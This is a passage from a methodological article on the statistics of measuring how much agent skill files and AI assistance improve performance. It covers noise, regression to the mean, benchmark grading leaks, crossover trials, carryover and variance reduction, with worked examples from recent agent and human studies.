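These explanations are plausible, but the drops are small. Each task had 18 × 3 = 54 runs per condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, is four fewer passes. Two of the tasks with an explanation lost only one pass. If agents pass a task half the time under both conditions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/54 + 0.25/54) = 9.6 points, so chance alone would often produce a drop of 7.4 points.

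### Thirty tasks with clear gains and none with a clear loss

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalyzed 8,769 public runs from the benchmark. Their data cover 83 of the tasks and 28 configurations, which only partly overlap with the original 18. They call each combination of a configuration and a task a cell, and most of their 1,531 cells have three runs per condition. The average score rose by 17.6 points, close to the original result. The score rose in 598 cells, stayed the same in 727 and fell in 206.

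They tested each task by shuffling the condition labels within its cells. With 83 tests at the 5% level, about four tasks would look significant by chance if none of the skill sets had any effect, so they instead limited the expected share of false positives among the significant tasks to 10%. Thirty tasks showed a significant gain and none showed a significant loss. Thirteen tasks showed an average loss, but the smallest uncorrected p-value among them was 0.14.

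The negative results were also unstable. The runs came in two batches, and eight of the 13 tasks appeared in both. Four of the eight switched between a gain and a loss. One of them, a process control task whose loss Li and colleagues had attributed to an overly heavy method, gained 14.3 points in one batch and lost 9.7 in the other, with identical skill files. The batches used different models and scaffolds, so some of the change may be real.

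The way a study scores timeouts also affects its results for single tasks. When 1,013 runs timed out without a score, Zhang and Long counted them as failures. Excluding those runs would have reduced the number of cells with a loss from 206 to 169 and changed the gain on 20 tasks by more than 5 points, but it would not have changed the main conclusions.

The lack of significant losses doesn't show that the skills are harmless. Zhang and Long estimate that three runs per condition can reliably detect a loss on a single task only if it exceeds roughly 24 to 30 points. The lower figure is the standard error of 9.6 points times 2.49, the multiplier for a one-sided test. With ten runs per condition, that figure would fall to about 13 points. Detecting a loss of 7.4 points with a two-sided test would take about 40 runs of the task per condition for each configuration.

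### Why apparent losses shrink on fresh runs

Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time whether or not it has the skill. The chance that three unaided runs all pass is 0.7³ = 0.34. When that happens, the measured baseline is 100% but the aided runs are still expected to average 70%, so the skill appears, on average, to lower the pass rate by 30 points. If the three unaided runs are repeated, the expected baseline is 70% and the expected loss is zero. This is regression to the mean, in which results that stand out partly because of luck tend to be less extreme when measured again.

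Limits on the score make the problem worse. If every unaided run passes, the skill can't raise the score, and a single failure among three aided runs looks like a 33-point loss. This is a ceiling effect. The corresponding floor effect occurs when every unaided run fails, because then no loss can appear, however bad the skill. Zhang and Long found that both were common:

| Score without the skill | Cells | Lower with the skill | Same | Higher with the skill |
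|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 921 | 0 | 519 | 402 |
| Between zero and 100% | 400 | 135 | 69 | 196 |
| 100% | 210 | 71 | 139 | 0 |

In 60% of the cells, the score without the skill was too low for a loss to be possible. Skills for easy tasks therefore had many more chances to look harmful than skills for hard ones. Nine tasks had skills that contained leftover files or pointed to a different algorithm from the reference solution, and their loss rate was higher than that of the other tasks (20.6% against 12.6%). But among cells where a loss was possible, the rates were almost equal, at 35.6% and 33.5%.

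Zhang and Long measured the size of the regression by setting aside one run from each condition. They used the remaining runs to select cells with an apparent loss, then checked those cells on the others. The selected cells lost 55.6 points on average in the runs used for selection and 6.9 points in the runs set aside. The first figure is large partly because most cells had only two runs per condition left for selection and nearly all scores were a pass or a failure, so the smallest loss that could appear was usually 50 points. When they instead selected cells with a baseline of at least 80%, the average loss was 20.8 points in the selection runs and 0.1 in the runs set aside.

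The 95% interval for the remaining loss runs from 0.7 to 12.9 points, so some skills seem to hurt some configurations, but the data are not sufficient to identify which ones. Among cells selected for an apparent loss, 24% showed a loss on the fresh pair of runs and 19% showed a gain.

### Rules that drop a skill after a lucky baseline

Skills appear to lower scores mostly where the agent does well without them, which suggests loading the skill only when the unaided score is below 80%. Zhang and Long first tried this rule on the recorded runs, using the aided score where the rule called for the skill and the unaided score elsewhere. The rule scored 2.7 points higher than always loading the skill. They then shuffled the condition labels within each cell, which removes any effect of the skills, and the rule still appeared to gain 3.5 points.

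This gain arises because the rule uses the same noisy unaided runs to decide whether to drop the skill and to score that decision. In the example with a 70% pass probability, all three unaided runs pass in 34% of cases. The rule then drops the skill and records a score of 100%, although the agent's true pass probability is 70%. This adds 0.34 × 30 ≈ 10 points to the average from luck alone.

They also tested random forests, which combine many decision trees to make predictions, with 17 features that included the baseline score and the size of the skill. The table gives each rule's gain, in percentage points, over always loading the skill.

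| Rule | On the recorded runs | After shuffling the labels | On fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the skill if the baseline is below 80% | +2.7 | +3.5 | 0.0 |
| Random forest that seeks the largest gain | +2.8 | +6.1 | −0.1 |
| Random forest that avoids likely losses | +1.7 | +5.5 | −0.9 |
| Keep whichever condition scored higher | +5.5 | +9.5 | −1.7 |

The rule that performed best on the recorded runs performed worst on new ones. It discarded useful skills after a few unlucky runs. The 95% interval for its loss was 0.3 to 3.0 points.

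One forest was barely better than guessing at predicting which cells would show a loss when it was tested on tasks outside its training data and only on cells where a loss could occur. Its AUC, here the probability that it ranks a cell with a loss above one without, was 0.55. The AUC was 0.88 when all cells were included, but checking only whether the baseline was above zero gave 0.85, because a cell with a baseline of zero cannot show a loss.

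Investigators can avoid the false gains by choosing skills on one set of runs and scoring them on another. They should also base the choice on several tasks. *Beyond Gain* (2026), a study of when to retire skills that a model no longer needs, found that three runs of a task gave fairly stable measurements of a skill on that task, but the correlation between a skill's results on two different tasks was only 0.41. Averaging over four tasks raised the reliability to about 0.7.

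Selecting on the aided runs creates a bias in the opposite direction. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) gives the example of a run whose outcome depends only on a coin toss. If an investigator keeps only the pairs in which the aided run came up heads, the aided score is 1 while an independent unaided run averages 0.5, so the skill appears to raise the score by 0.5. The same bias can arise when a study counts only the aided runs in which the agent opened the skill. In SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenHands scaffold opened a relevant skill in 54% of its aided runs. It passed 68.7% of those runs and 52.8% of all its aided runs. The agent may open skills more often on tasks it finds easier, so only the 52.8% figure is comparable with its unaided pass rate of 33.8%.

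### Significant results exaggerate small gains

Reporting only significant results also selects for lucky ones. In the 100-task study with the less consistent agent, the run variance was 1/6 in each condition and the task-effect variance was 0.04. With one run per task in each condition, the standard error is 6.1 points, so an estimate must reach 12.0 points to be significant. If the true gain is 3 points, the study has about 8% power, and even the smallest significant gain is four times the true gain.

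| True gain | Power | Smallest significant gain | Average significant gain | Average divided by true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8% | 12.0 points | 14.7 points | 4.9 |
| 10 points | 37% | 12.0 points | 16.2 points | 1.6 |
| 17.1 points | 80% | 12.0 points | 19.2 points | 1.1 |

If the true gain is 3 points, about one in 11 significant results would also have the wrong sign, making a helpful skill look harmful. Adequate power makes both errors much less likely. Ten runs per condition would lower the threshold for significance to 5.3 points, but power would still be only about 20%.

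This problem affects studies that test many skills with little data on each. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering. For each skill, a model wrote ten requirements that the skill should help with, along with automated tests. Each of four configurations attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without, which gave 3,920 pairs. The average share of tests passed rose only from 76.6% without the skills to 76.9% with them.

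A sign-flip test on each skill's ten requirements classified four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no detectable effect. But if all 98 skills were useless, a test at the 5% level could label about five of them, so six labels are weak evidence that any particular skill matters. Two of the six results have other support. The *viper-configuration* skill raised the score by 17.7 points, and all 40 aided runs used the required software library, compared with 20 of the 40 unaided runs. The *asyncio-patterns* skill lowered the score by 17.0 points, with similar losses in all four configurations. The effects of the other four skills were between 3 and 5 points and may be exaggerated or due to chance.

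Han and colleagues acknowledge that the study also does not show that 92 skills are useless. In 6.1% of the pairs, the two runs differed by at least half of the tests. Those pairs alone imply a standard error of about 4 points for a typical skill in one configuration, and therefore a minimum detectable effect of at least 11 points.

Han and colleagues also conclude that a skill's value depends on the configuration. The correlation between skills' gains in any two configurations was between −0.11 and 0.21, and 40 of the 98 skills improved performance in one scaffold but reduced it in another running the same model. Noise would produce much the same pattern. If three-quarters of the variance in the measured gains were noise, the correlation between two configurations would be only 0.25 even if every skill had the same effect in both.

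Their transcripts give better evidence for the claim. A skill for the testing tool Vitest raised one configuration's score by 41.3 points. That configuration installed Vitest every time with the skill, but for only four of the ten requirements without it. The other three configurations already installed it in nine or ten of their runs without the skill, so they had little to gain.

### What the measured gain consists of

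Even a precisely estimated average gain may come partly from something other than useful know-how. Zhang and Long compared the benchmark's task descriptions, skills and grading programs and found three tasks where the skill included a grading requirement missing from the task description.

In one task, the agent must calculate the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate. The grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of 3,878.27 km, which requires a particular map projection. The skill names the projection, but the task description does not. Zhang and Long submitted the great-circle distance, 3,552.98 km, and it failed. In another task, the agent must fill a spreadsheet with formulas, but the grader reads only stored results. A workbook without stored results passed three of six tests, while one with the same formulas and stored results passed all six. The third task is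 about floods, but its description does not define a flood. The skill supplies the definition that the grader uses.

The average gain on these three tasks was 68.4 points. They make up 4% of the cells but account for 17% of the total gain, and removing them lowers the average from 17.6 to 15.3 points. Some of the gain on them may be real, because an experienced analyst would know to save a spreadsheet's calculated results, and the skills contain other guidance too. To measure how much of the gain came from the grading rules, an investigator would have to rerun the tasks with those rules in the task description, so that both conditions had them. Zhang and Long had also not yet audited two other tasks with similarly large gains, of 78.1 and 68.5 points.

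Agents in the "without" condition sometimes had skills too. OpenHands comes with 48 built-in skills. In the audited records, the agent's opening instructions listed them in 155 of 184 aided runs and in four of six unaided ones. The benchmark therefore often measures the value of adding a few task-specific skills to a large general set when it uses OpenHands. For three models that ran in both OpenHands and their makers' own scaffolds, the average gain was 15.3 points in OpenHands and 20.9 in the others. The built-in skills may explain some of that difference, but other features of the scaffolds may also contribute.

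Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, 2026) argue that the control condition should include other skills. If the unaided agent has an empty skills folder, the measured gain includes both the effect of the skill's content and the effect of having any skill available. They therefore give the agent the same unrelated skills in both conditions and add or remove only the skill they are testing. This matches ordinary use, where agents have many skills installed. By this reasoning, the built-in skills are a reasonable baseline if they are present equally in both conditions, but six unaided records are too few to confirm that they are.

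The outcome measure can also favor the aided condition. Across 947 paired cases, Kevin and colleagues report an average gain of 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their score combines six measures, one of which includes whether the agent opened the expected skill file, which unaided agents don't have. The gain was 0.180 on only the two measures of whether the agent got the task right.

### Separating a skill's content from its length

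A skill also makes the prompt longer, which can affect an agent regardless of the skill's content. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control for this. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) added one in a study of web development. It tested 31 public skills on 50 projects with 20 tasks each, using 117 pairs of a skill and a suitable project. Four models worked on each pair three times with no skill, three times with the suitable skill, and three times with an irrelevant skill of about the same length. Comparing the irrelevant skill with no skill shows the effect of length, and comparing it with the suitable skill shows the effect of content.

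Skills lowered every model's average share of tasks passed within two attempts, contrary to the SkillsBench result. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Total effect | Effect of length | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

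Yang and Fan conclude that length distracted the first two models and that the skills' content misled the other two. The evidence for distraction is fairly good, because both intervals for the effect of length exclude zero, but the evidence for misleading content is much weaker. Across three repetitions with Sonnet 4, the overall score varied by 4.4 points without skills and 3.6 points with them, which suggests a standard error of about 2 points for the difference between conditions. That is larger than either content effect.

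The result makes it unlikely that length explains the 16.6-point gain, although these models are older and the tasks differ from those in SkillsBench. If irrelevant text usually hurts or does nothing, the skills' content would show the same or a larger benefit when compared with a length-matched control.

Yang and Fan then tested which parts of a skill help by removing its positive rules, its warnings or its code examples. They used five skill–project pairs that had shown gains in the main experiment, and reused those runs to represent the complete skill. If luck raised the scores in those runs, removing any part would seem to lower the score, making every part look useful. With Sonnet 4 excluded, the three parts appeared to contribute 4.6, 6.1 and 4.2 points, although the whole skill added only 6.1. The parts may depend on one another, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.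 Fresh runs with the complete skill would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Why the studies report different averages

Studies commonly run each task three times, and *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) did the same. Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) used more runs in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*. They had a model write skills from records of earlier runs, then tested the skills on other tasks. They compared six ways of producing a skill, which differed in the skill's format and in which runs the model saw. An agent attempted every task five times with each kind of skill, and they compared the results with five or ten unaided runs.

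| Study | Tasks | Runs per task and condition | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 87 | 3 in each of 18 configurations | +16.6 |
| Han and colleagues | 980 | 1 in each of 4 configurations | +0.3 |
| Yang and Fan | 1,000 | 3 for each of 4 models | −4.2 to −1.3 |
| Kang and colleagues, business support | 514 | 5 with; 5 or 10 without | −0.5 to +3.8 |
| Kang and colleagues, professional services | 480 | 5 with; 10 without | +0.4 to +1.6 |

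The choice of tasks and skills is a likely reason for the gap between 16.6 points and the other results. Run noise can't explain it, because each study averages over thousands of runs. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and required tasks to be much easier with skills than without. They also chose skills from the top quarter of their quality ratings. Their average therefore measures the gain from good skills on tasks that need them. Han and colleagues started from public skills and didn't select tasks by whether skills helped. Their agents also passed 76.6% of the tests without skills, which left less room for improvement.

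Kang and colleagues used about 500 tasks in each of two benchmarks, enough to detect an average gain of about 3 points in business support and 2 in professional services. The largest gain in business support was 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 6.1. The p-value is about 0.001, which remains significant after correction for six comparisons, but because this gain is the largest of six estimates, it is probably somewhat too high.

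The smaller gains are less certain. In professional services, two of the six intervals exclude zero, but the smallest p-value after correction is 0.16. In individual fields of business support, such as car insurance or retail, the best kind of skill appeared to add 5 to 7 points. None of those gains was significant at the 5% level after correction with the tests that Kang and colleagues chose for each field, although one in car insurance came very close (p = 0.0501).

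Most of Kang and colleagues' unaided runs were also older than the aided ones, so changes in the hosted model could have affected the comparison. In a pilot with 24 tasks, the agent passed 33.8% of the earlier unaided runs but 25.8% of new ones. Some of that 8-point drop may be chance, but it is twice as large as the biggest average gain in the study. If the model had become worse, comparing new aided runs with old unaided ones would understate the benefit of the skills. Kang and colleagues collected new unaided runs for two of the five business-support fields, retail and hotel booking, but relied on the earlier runs for the other three fields and all of the professional-services tasks.

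## Crossover designs, in which each participant works both ways

People can't repeat a task from a fresh start as agents can, but a crossover design can still compare each person with themselves, because every participant works both with and without AI assistance. In the simplest version, a random half of the participants have assistance in the first of two sessions and work without it in the second, and the other half do the reverse. In a parallel design, each participant works under only one condition.

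### How many fewer people a crossover needs

Let s² be the variance of people's scores, assumed equal in both conditions, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's aided and unaided scores. A parallel study splits N people into two groups of N/2, so the variance of its estimated uplift is

s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2) = 4s²/N

In a crossover, one person's paired difference has a variance of 2s²(1 − ρ), so the variance of the average over N people is

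2s²(1 − ρ)/N

For the same precision, the crossover therefore needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a parallel study. The division by 2 arises because everyone contributes to both conditions. The factor 1 − ρ is the usual reduction from pairing, which here cancels differences in skill between people. The table shows how many people a crossover needs to match a parallel study of 100.

| Correlation between a person's two scores | People needed | Sessions in total |
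|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 35 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 20 |

The 100-person study from the first section had a minimum detectable effect of 27.7 points. If it were run as a crossover with ρ = 0.5, the minimum would be 13.9 points.

*Crossover trials*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, analyzes a bed-wetting trial in which 29 children took a drug and a placebo for 14 days each, in random order. The researchers counted dry nights. The standard deviation was 2.84 nights between children and 2.32 nights within a child, which gives a correlation of 0.60. A parallel trial would have needed about 145 children for the same precision.

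The correlation ρ between participants' scores with and without AI rises with the number of tasks per session, because a single pass or failure is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose pass probabilities average 50% and have a standard deviation of 20 points across people. With one task per session, ρ is only 0.16. With ten equally hard tasks, it is 0.66. The correlation is also lower if AI helps some people much more than others.

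Researchers get this benefit only if they analyze the paired differences. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) examined 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments and found that 60 presented their results as if separate groups had received the two treatments.

### Practice cancels but carryover does not

People often do better in the second session because they have practiced, or worse because they are bored. Such a change is a period effect. If it adds β to every second-session score, the two groups have these average scores:

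| Group | First session | Second session | Aided minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid first | baseline + uplift | baseline + β | uplift − β |
| Aid second | baseline | baseline + uplift + β | uplift + β |

Averaging the last column over the two groups removes β. If everyone worked without the aid first, practice and uplift would be impossible to separate.

The investigator should calculate the average difference in each group, then give the two averages equal weight when combining them. Pooling all participants gives the larger group more weight, so part of the period effect remains. In the bed-wetting trial, 17 children took the drug first and 12 took the placebo first. Equal weighting gives a benefit of 2.04 dry nights, while pooling gives 2.17.

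Carryover occurs when having the aid in the first session still affects performance in the second. If it adds γ to the unaided scores of the aid-first group, that group's difference becomes uplift − β − γ, and the average of the two groups becomes

uplift − γ/2

Suppose a model raises scores by 10 points, and people who use it first keep 4 points of that gain when they later work alone. The study's estimate of the uplift will then average 8 points. If those people instead score 4 points lower alone than they otherwise would, because they have lost practice or motivation, the estimate will average 12 points. Adding participants narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias.

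The saving also assumes that the aid has the same effect in both sessions. If the uplift is 12 points in the first session and 6 in the second, the crossover estimates the average, 9. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting guideline for crossover trials, that this pattern looks the same as carryover in a two-session design.

Because people remember tasks, the two sessions usually need different task sets of similar difficulty. If everyone does set A first and set B second, any difference in difficulty becomes part of the period effect and cancels out, but AI assistance may still help more with one set than the other. Using both sets in both sessions, with four groups instead of two, separates the effect of the task set from the effect of the session.

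### Why a break may not be enough

Medical trials reduce carryover with a washout, a break between treatments that lets the effects of the first wear off. Dwan and colleagues quote a trial that waited two weeks because that was at least five half-lives of either drug. They consider crossovers most suitable for stable conditions and for treatments with short-lived, reversible effects.

No one knows how quickly people forget what they learn from an AI model. A participant who sees a model break a problem into steps may use the same steps a month later. Using AI in the first session may also hurt later performance, if a participant lets the model do the thinking and so gets less practice than the others. A longer break between sessions allows more forgetting, but it also gives participants more time to drop out or to use AI elsewhere.

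For years, statisticians tried to solve the problem with a two-stage procedure. They first tested for carryover by comparing the two groups' average totals over both sessions, since a nonzero γ changes only the aid-first group's total. If the test was significant, they used only the first session, as in a parallel study. Otherwise, they used both.

This test has little power because it adds each person's two scores, which keeps the differences in skill between people that subtracting the scores would remove. The standard error of the estimated carryover is 2√((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times that of the estimated uplift, or four times as large at the bed-wetting trial's correlation of 0.60. In that trial, carryover of 4 nights would have shifted the estimated benefit of the drug by 2 nights, about as much as the benefit measured, and the test would have detected it only about a third of the time.

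A significant carryover test causes a different problem. The totals it compares include the first-session scores, so when chance makes the totals differ, the first-session scores usually differ too. Suppose the aid has no effect, there is no carryover, ρ is 0.5 and both tests use the 5% level. When the carryover test is significant, the first-session comparison will also be significant about half the time, which raises the procedure's overall false positive rate from 5% to about 7%.

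Peter Freeman exposed these flaws in 1989. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, confirms them with a simulation and notes that the procedure was still in use more than 30 years later. For example, *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* found significant carryover on a calculation test and analyzed only the first period for that test, but used both periods for two other tests.

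Measuring everyone again just before the second session does not solve the problem of carryover either. Senn concludes in *The AB/BA crossover* that any rational analysis depends on assumptions about carryover. The investigator therefore has to decide before the study whether carryover is likely to be small. If a session with the model would teach people how to do the task, a parallel design is safer, even though it needs several times as many participants.

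### A week between two inspections

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), 34 computer engineering students looked for flaws in software requirements, such as vague wording or contradictory numbers, once with ChatGPT and once without it, a week apart. The researchers formed two groups of 17 with similar self-rated experience. If ρ, the correlation between a participant's two scores, was 0.5, a crossover of this size could detect a difference of about 0.48 standard deviations, while in a parallel study with 34 people the difference would have to be about 0.96.

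The outcome was an F1 score, which rises as participants find more real flaws and falls as they raise more false alarms. Participants scored about 8% higher without ChatGPT and took a similar amount of time either way. The intervals around the two averages overlap, but the comparison should rest on the interval around the difference, because participants' skill affects both averages. The analysis held constant how long participants took and how many requirements they checked with ChatGPT, so the 8% is not quite the total effect of having ChatGPT available.

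Scores rose between sessions by about 12% in the group that started without ChatGPT and 7% in the group that started with it. (A summary in the paper gives 6% for the second group.) Both groups inspected requirements for the game Arkanoid first and for Snake a week later, so scores could have risen because of practice or because the Snake document was easier.

Broccia and colleagues interpret the difference between 12% and 7% as carryover, and suggest that starting with ChatGPT slows learning. That is plausible, but the design can't separate carryover from the effect of ChatGPT itself. Both figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for whether participants had ChatGPT. If they were raw changes, the group that gained ChatGPT would have improved by 12% and the group that lost it by 7%, and ChatGPT would have raised scores by (12 − 7)/2 = 2.5%.

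A two-session crossover produces only four averages, one for each group in each session. These are just enough to estimate a baseline, a session effect, an order effect and the effect of ChatGPT. Any estimate of a further difference in how much the groups learned has to rely on the model's other assumptions. A third session in which everyone worked without ChatGPT would give better evidence of that difference.

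### A month between two sets of X-rays

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, used a longer break of 28 days between sessions. They had 68 Hungarian high school students judge whether the same 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI classifier that was right 70% of the time. They randomly assigned 34 students to each order.

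Of the 68 students, 17 missed the second session, seven who had started alone and ten who had started with AI. A paired difference requires both scores, so these students' first sessions did not contribute to the results. Losing a quarter of the participants raises the minimum detectable effect by about 15%. The remaining 51 could still provide the precision of a parallel study of 204 people if the correlation between each student's two scores (ρ) was 0.5.

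Bias from dropout is harder to rule out. If students who disliked working alone were less likely to return, the two groups would no longer be comparable. Baltay and colleagues attribute the absences to illness and scheduling conflicts, and a split of seven to ten could easily be due to chance. But they had background data on only seven of the 17, all from the group that started alone.

Accuracy against the image collection's original labels rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it (p = 0.002). A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the images and judged 23 of them too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, an increase that was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178).

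Baltay and colleagues found no detectable carryover (p = 0.554), but they used the same weak test as the two-stage procedure. The AI session provides better evidence, because students recorded a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's answer and could then change it. Their accuracy before seeing the answer was 60.4% on the original labels, the same as in the session without AI. After seeing it, they corrected 184 wrong answers and changed 59 correct answers to wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points over 2,550 decisions.

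This before-and-after comparison needs no second session, so neither dropout nor the period effect can distort it. But it measures only the help that AI gives after a student has committed to an answer. A person who sees the AI's answer immediately may never form an independent judgment.

### Switching conditions from task to task

A study can also switch each participant between conditions many times. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the software projects they worked on. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. AI was allowed for 136 tasks and prohibited for 110.

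Tasks took 19% longer (95% interval, 2% to 39%) when the developers could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Because each developer worked on many tasks under both conditions, slow and fast developers affected both averages. Random assignment also spread the effects of practice and fatigue across both conditions, although the developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. Carryover was still possible because a developer could learn something about a project from AI and use it on the next task. The researchers found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but this doesn't rule out that kind of carryover.

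METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the 10 returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse.

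If developers withhold tasks on which AI would save them the most time, the study will underestimate the average saving. Randomization can't correct this, because the withheld tasks never enter the study. Suppose AI cuts the time by 10% on three-fifths of a developer's tasks and by 50% on the rest, for an average saving of 26%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with the larger saving, the average for the submitted tasks is 20%. Adding more tasks chosen in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on 20%.

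Some developers also failed to finish tasks when the study prohibited AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest unaided tasks, the completed ones make unaided work look faster than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explores how much selection could matter and arrives at a 20% speedup, but it uses assumptions chosen to favor large speedups.

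METR is considering several changes, including shorter and better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI might be even less willing to join. The study would also lose the precision of comparing each person with themselves. Fixed tasks seem the most direct way to prevent developers from withholding tasks, but they are less realistic than people's own work.

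### Variation among people and among tasks

A crossover removes differences in general skill but not differences in how much the aid helps each person. In *Crossover trials, degrees of freedom, the carryover problem and its dual*, Senn and Hildebrand (1991) noted that statisticians had studied carryover at length but paid little attention to this variation.

Suppose P people each attempt the same T tasks, half with the aid and half without it, and the study rotates the assignments so that each task appears equally often under both conditions. Let ω²(people) and ω²(tasks) be the variances of the true uplift across people and across tasks, and let σ² be the remaining variance of a single score. Then

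standard error = √(ω²(people)/P + ω²(tasks)/T + 4σ²/(P × T))

Adding tasks reduces the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged. The table assumes that the uplift has a standard deviation of 15 points across people and 20 points across tasks, and that σ² is 0.15.

| People | Tasks | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 20 | 100 | 4.3 points | 12.0 points |
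| 20 | Unlimited | 3.4 points | 9.4 points |
| 100 | 20 | 5.0 points | 14.1 points |
| Unlimited | 20 | 4.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 2.6 points | 7.3 points |

A study with 20 people cannot bring the minimum detectable effect below 9.4 points by adding tasks, because a different 20 people might benefit more or less from AI assistance. The limit is 12.5 points for a study that has 20 tasks and adds only people. Detecting an effect smaller than 9.4 points therefore takes more than 20 people and more than 20 tasks.

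In METR's first trial, 16 developers each completed about 15 of their own tasks. If the effect of AI on completion time had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across developers, a trial with 16 developers could not reliably detect an average effect smaller than about 14 points, even with thousands of tasks. The extra tasks would give precise results only for those 16 people.

The X-ray study had the opposite weakness, because its main analysis accounted for repeated answers from the same student but not for chance in which 50 images were selected. On the original labels, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 7.7 points on the 23 ambiguous images and by 2.5 points on the other 27. A set with fewer ambiguous images could therefore have produced a noticeably smaller gain, however many students took part. Baltay and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model variation among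 participants and images together.

### Resetting and interleaving agents

If an agent starts each run with an empty memory, the order of the conditions has no effect on what it knows, so an uplift study needs no washout and no second set of similar tasks. Kang and colleagues describe this lack of memory as a drawback in business use, because an agent that works out how to process one customer's return has to work it out again for the next customer.

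Carryover returns when an agent keeps memory between runs. Suppose instructions raise an agent's success rate from 40% to 50%, and the agent saves the instructions in notes that it can read on later runs of the same task. If half of the tasks start with the aided run, the unaided runs on those tasks will also succeed 50% of the time, and the measured uplift will be 5 points instead of 10. If the notes are useful for every task and the agent keeps them throughout the study, nearly all unaided runs will follow an aided one, and the measured uplift will almost disappear. Files left in a shared workspace can have the same effect.

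The investigator can restore the same saved state before every run unless memory is part of what the study tests. In that case, each condition needs its own memory, which develops over a series of tasks. The whole series counts as one repetition, for the same reason that Lehmann and Vahdati had to count lineages instead of games.

A reset also can't undo changes to a hosted model, so an update during the study acts as a period effect. Suppose an investigator runs 100 tasks without instructions and then the same 100 with them, and an update between the two runs lowers success rates by 8 points. A true uplift of 10 points would then appear as 2 points.

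Interleaving prevents this by mixing the two conditions over time. If the investigator randomizes the order of all 200 runs and the update comes halfway through, chance imbalance between the conditions would typically shift the estimated uplift by only about 0.6 points. Running each task's two conditions back to back, in random order, is better still, because the update can then fall between the two runs of only one task and shift the estimate by at most 8/100 = 0.08 points.

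Interleaving is harder with people, because each switch from aided to unaided work can cause carryover. With agents, it has little downside as long as each run has a separate workspace. If the provider announces an update partway through the study, interleaving also lets the investigator compare the uplift before and after it, because both periods include both conditions.

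## Variance reduction methods from online A/B tests

When carryover rules out a crossover, an uplift study has to compare separate groups of people, and differences in skill add noise. Technology companies have the same problem in A/B tests, where they randomly show some users a new version of a product and the rest the old one, then compare an outcome such as purchases. Users usually differ from one another far more than the new version changes their behavior, so companies have developed ways to subtract the predictable part of those differences.

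### Adjusting for a pretest

The best-known method is CUPED ("controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data"), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2013. It corrects for chance differences between the groups using a covariate, a quantity that the treatment can't affect. Companies usually choose the same users' behavior before the experiment. A human uplift study could use a pretest, a set of similar tasks that everyone completes without AI before the trial starts. If Y is the outcome, X is the pretest score and bars mark group averages,

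adjusted uplift = (Ȳ(with) − Ȳ(without)) − θ × (X̄(with) − X̄(without))

Random assignment makes the expected pretest difference zero, so subtracting a fixed multiple of it introduces no bias. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, derive the coefficient that gives the smallest variance:

θ = covariance of X and Y / variance of X

Using this coefficient reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the pretest and the outcome.

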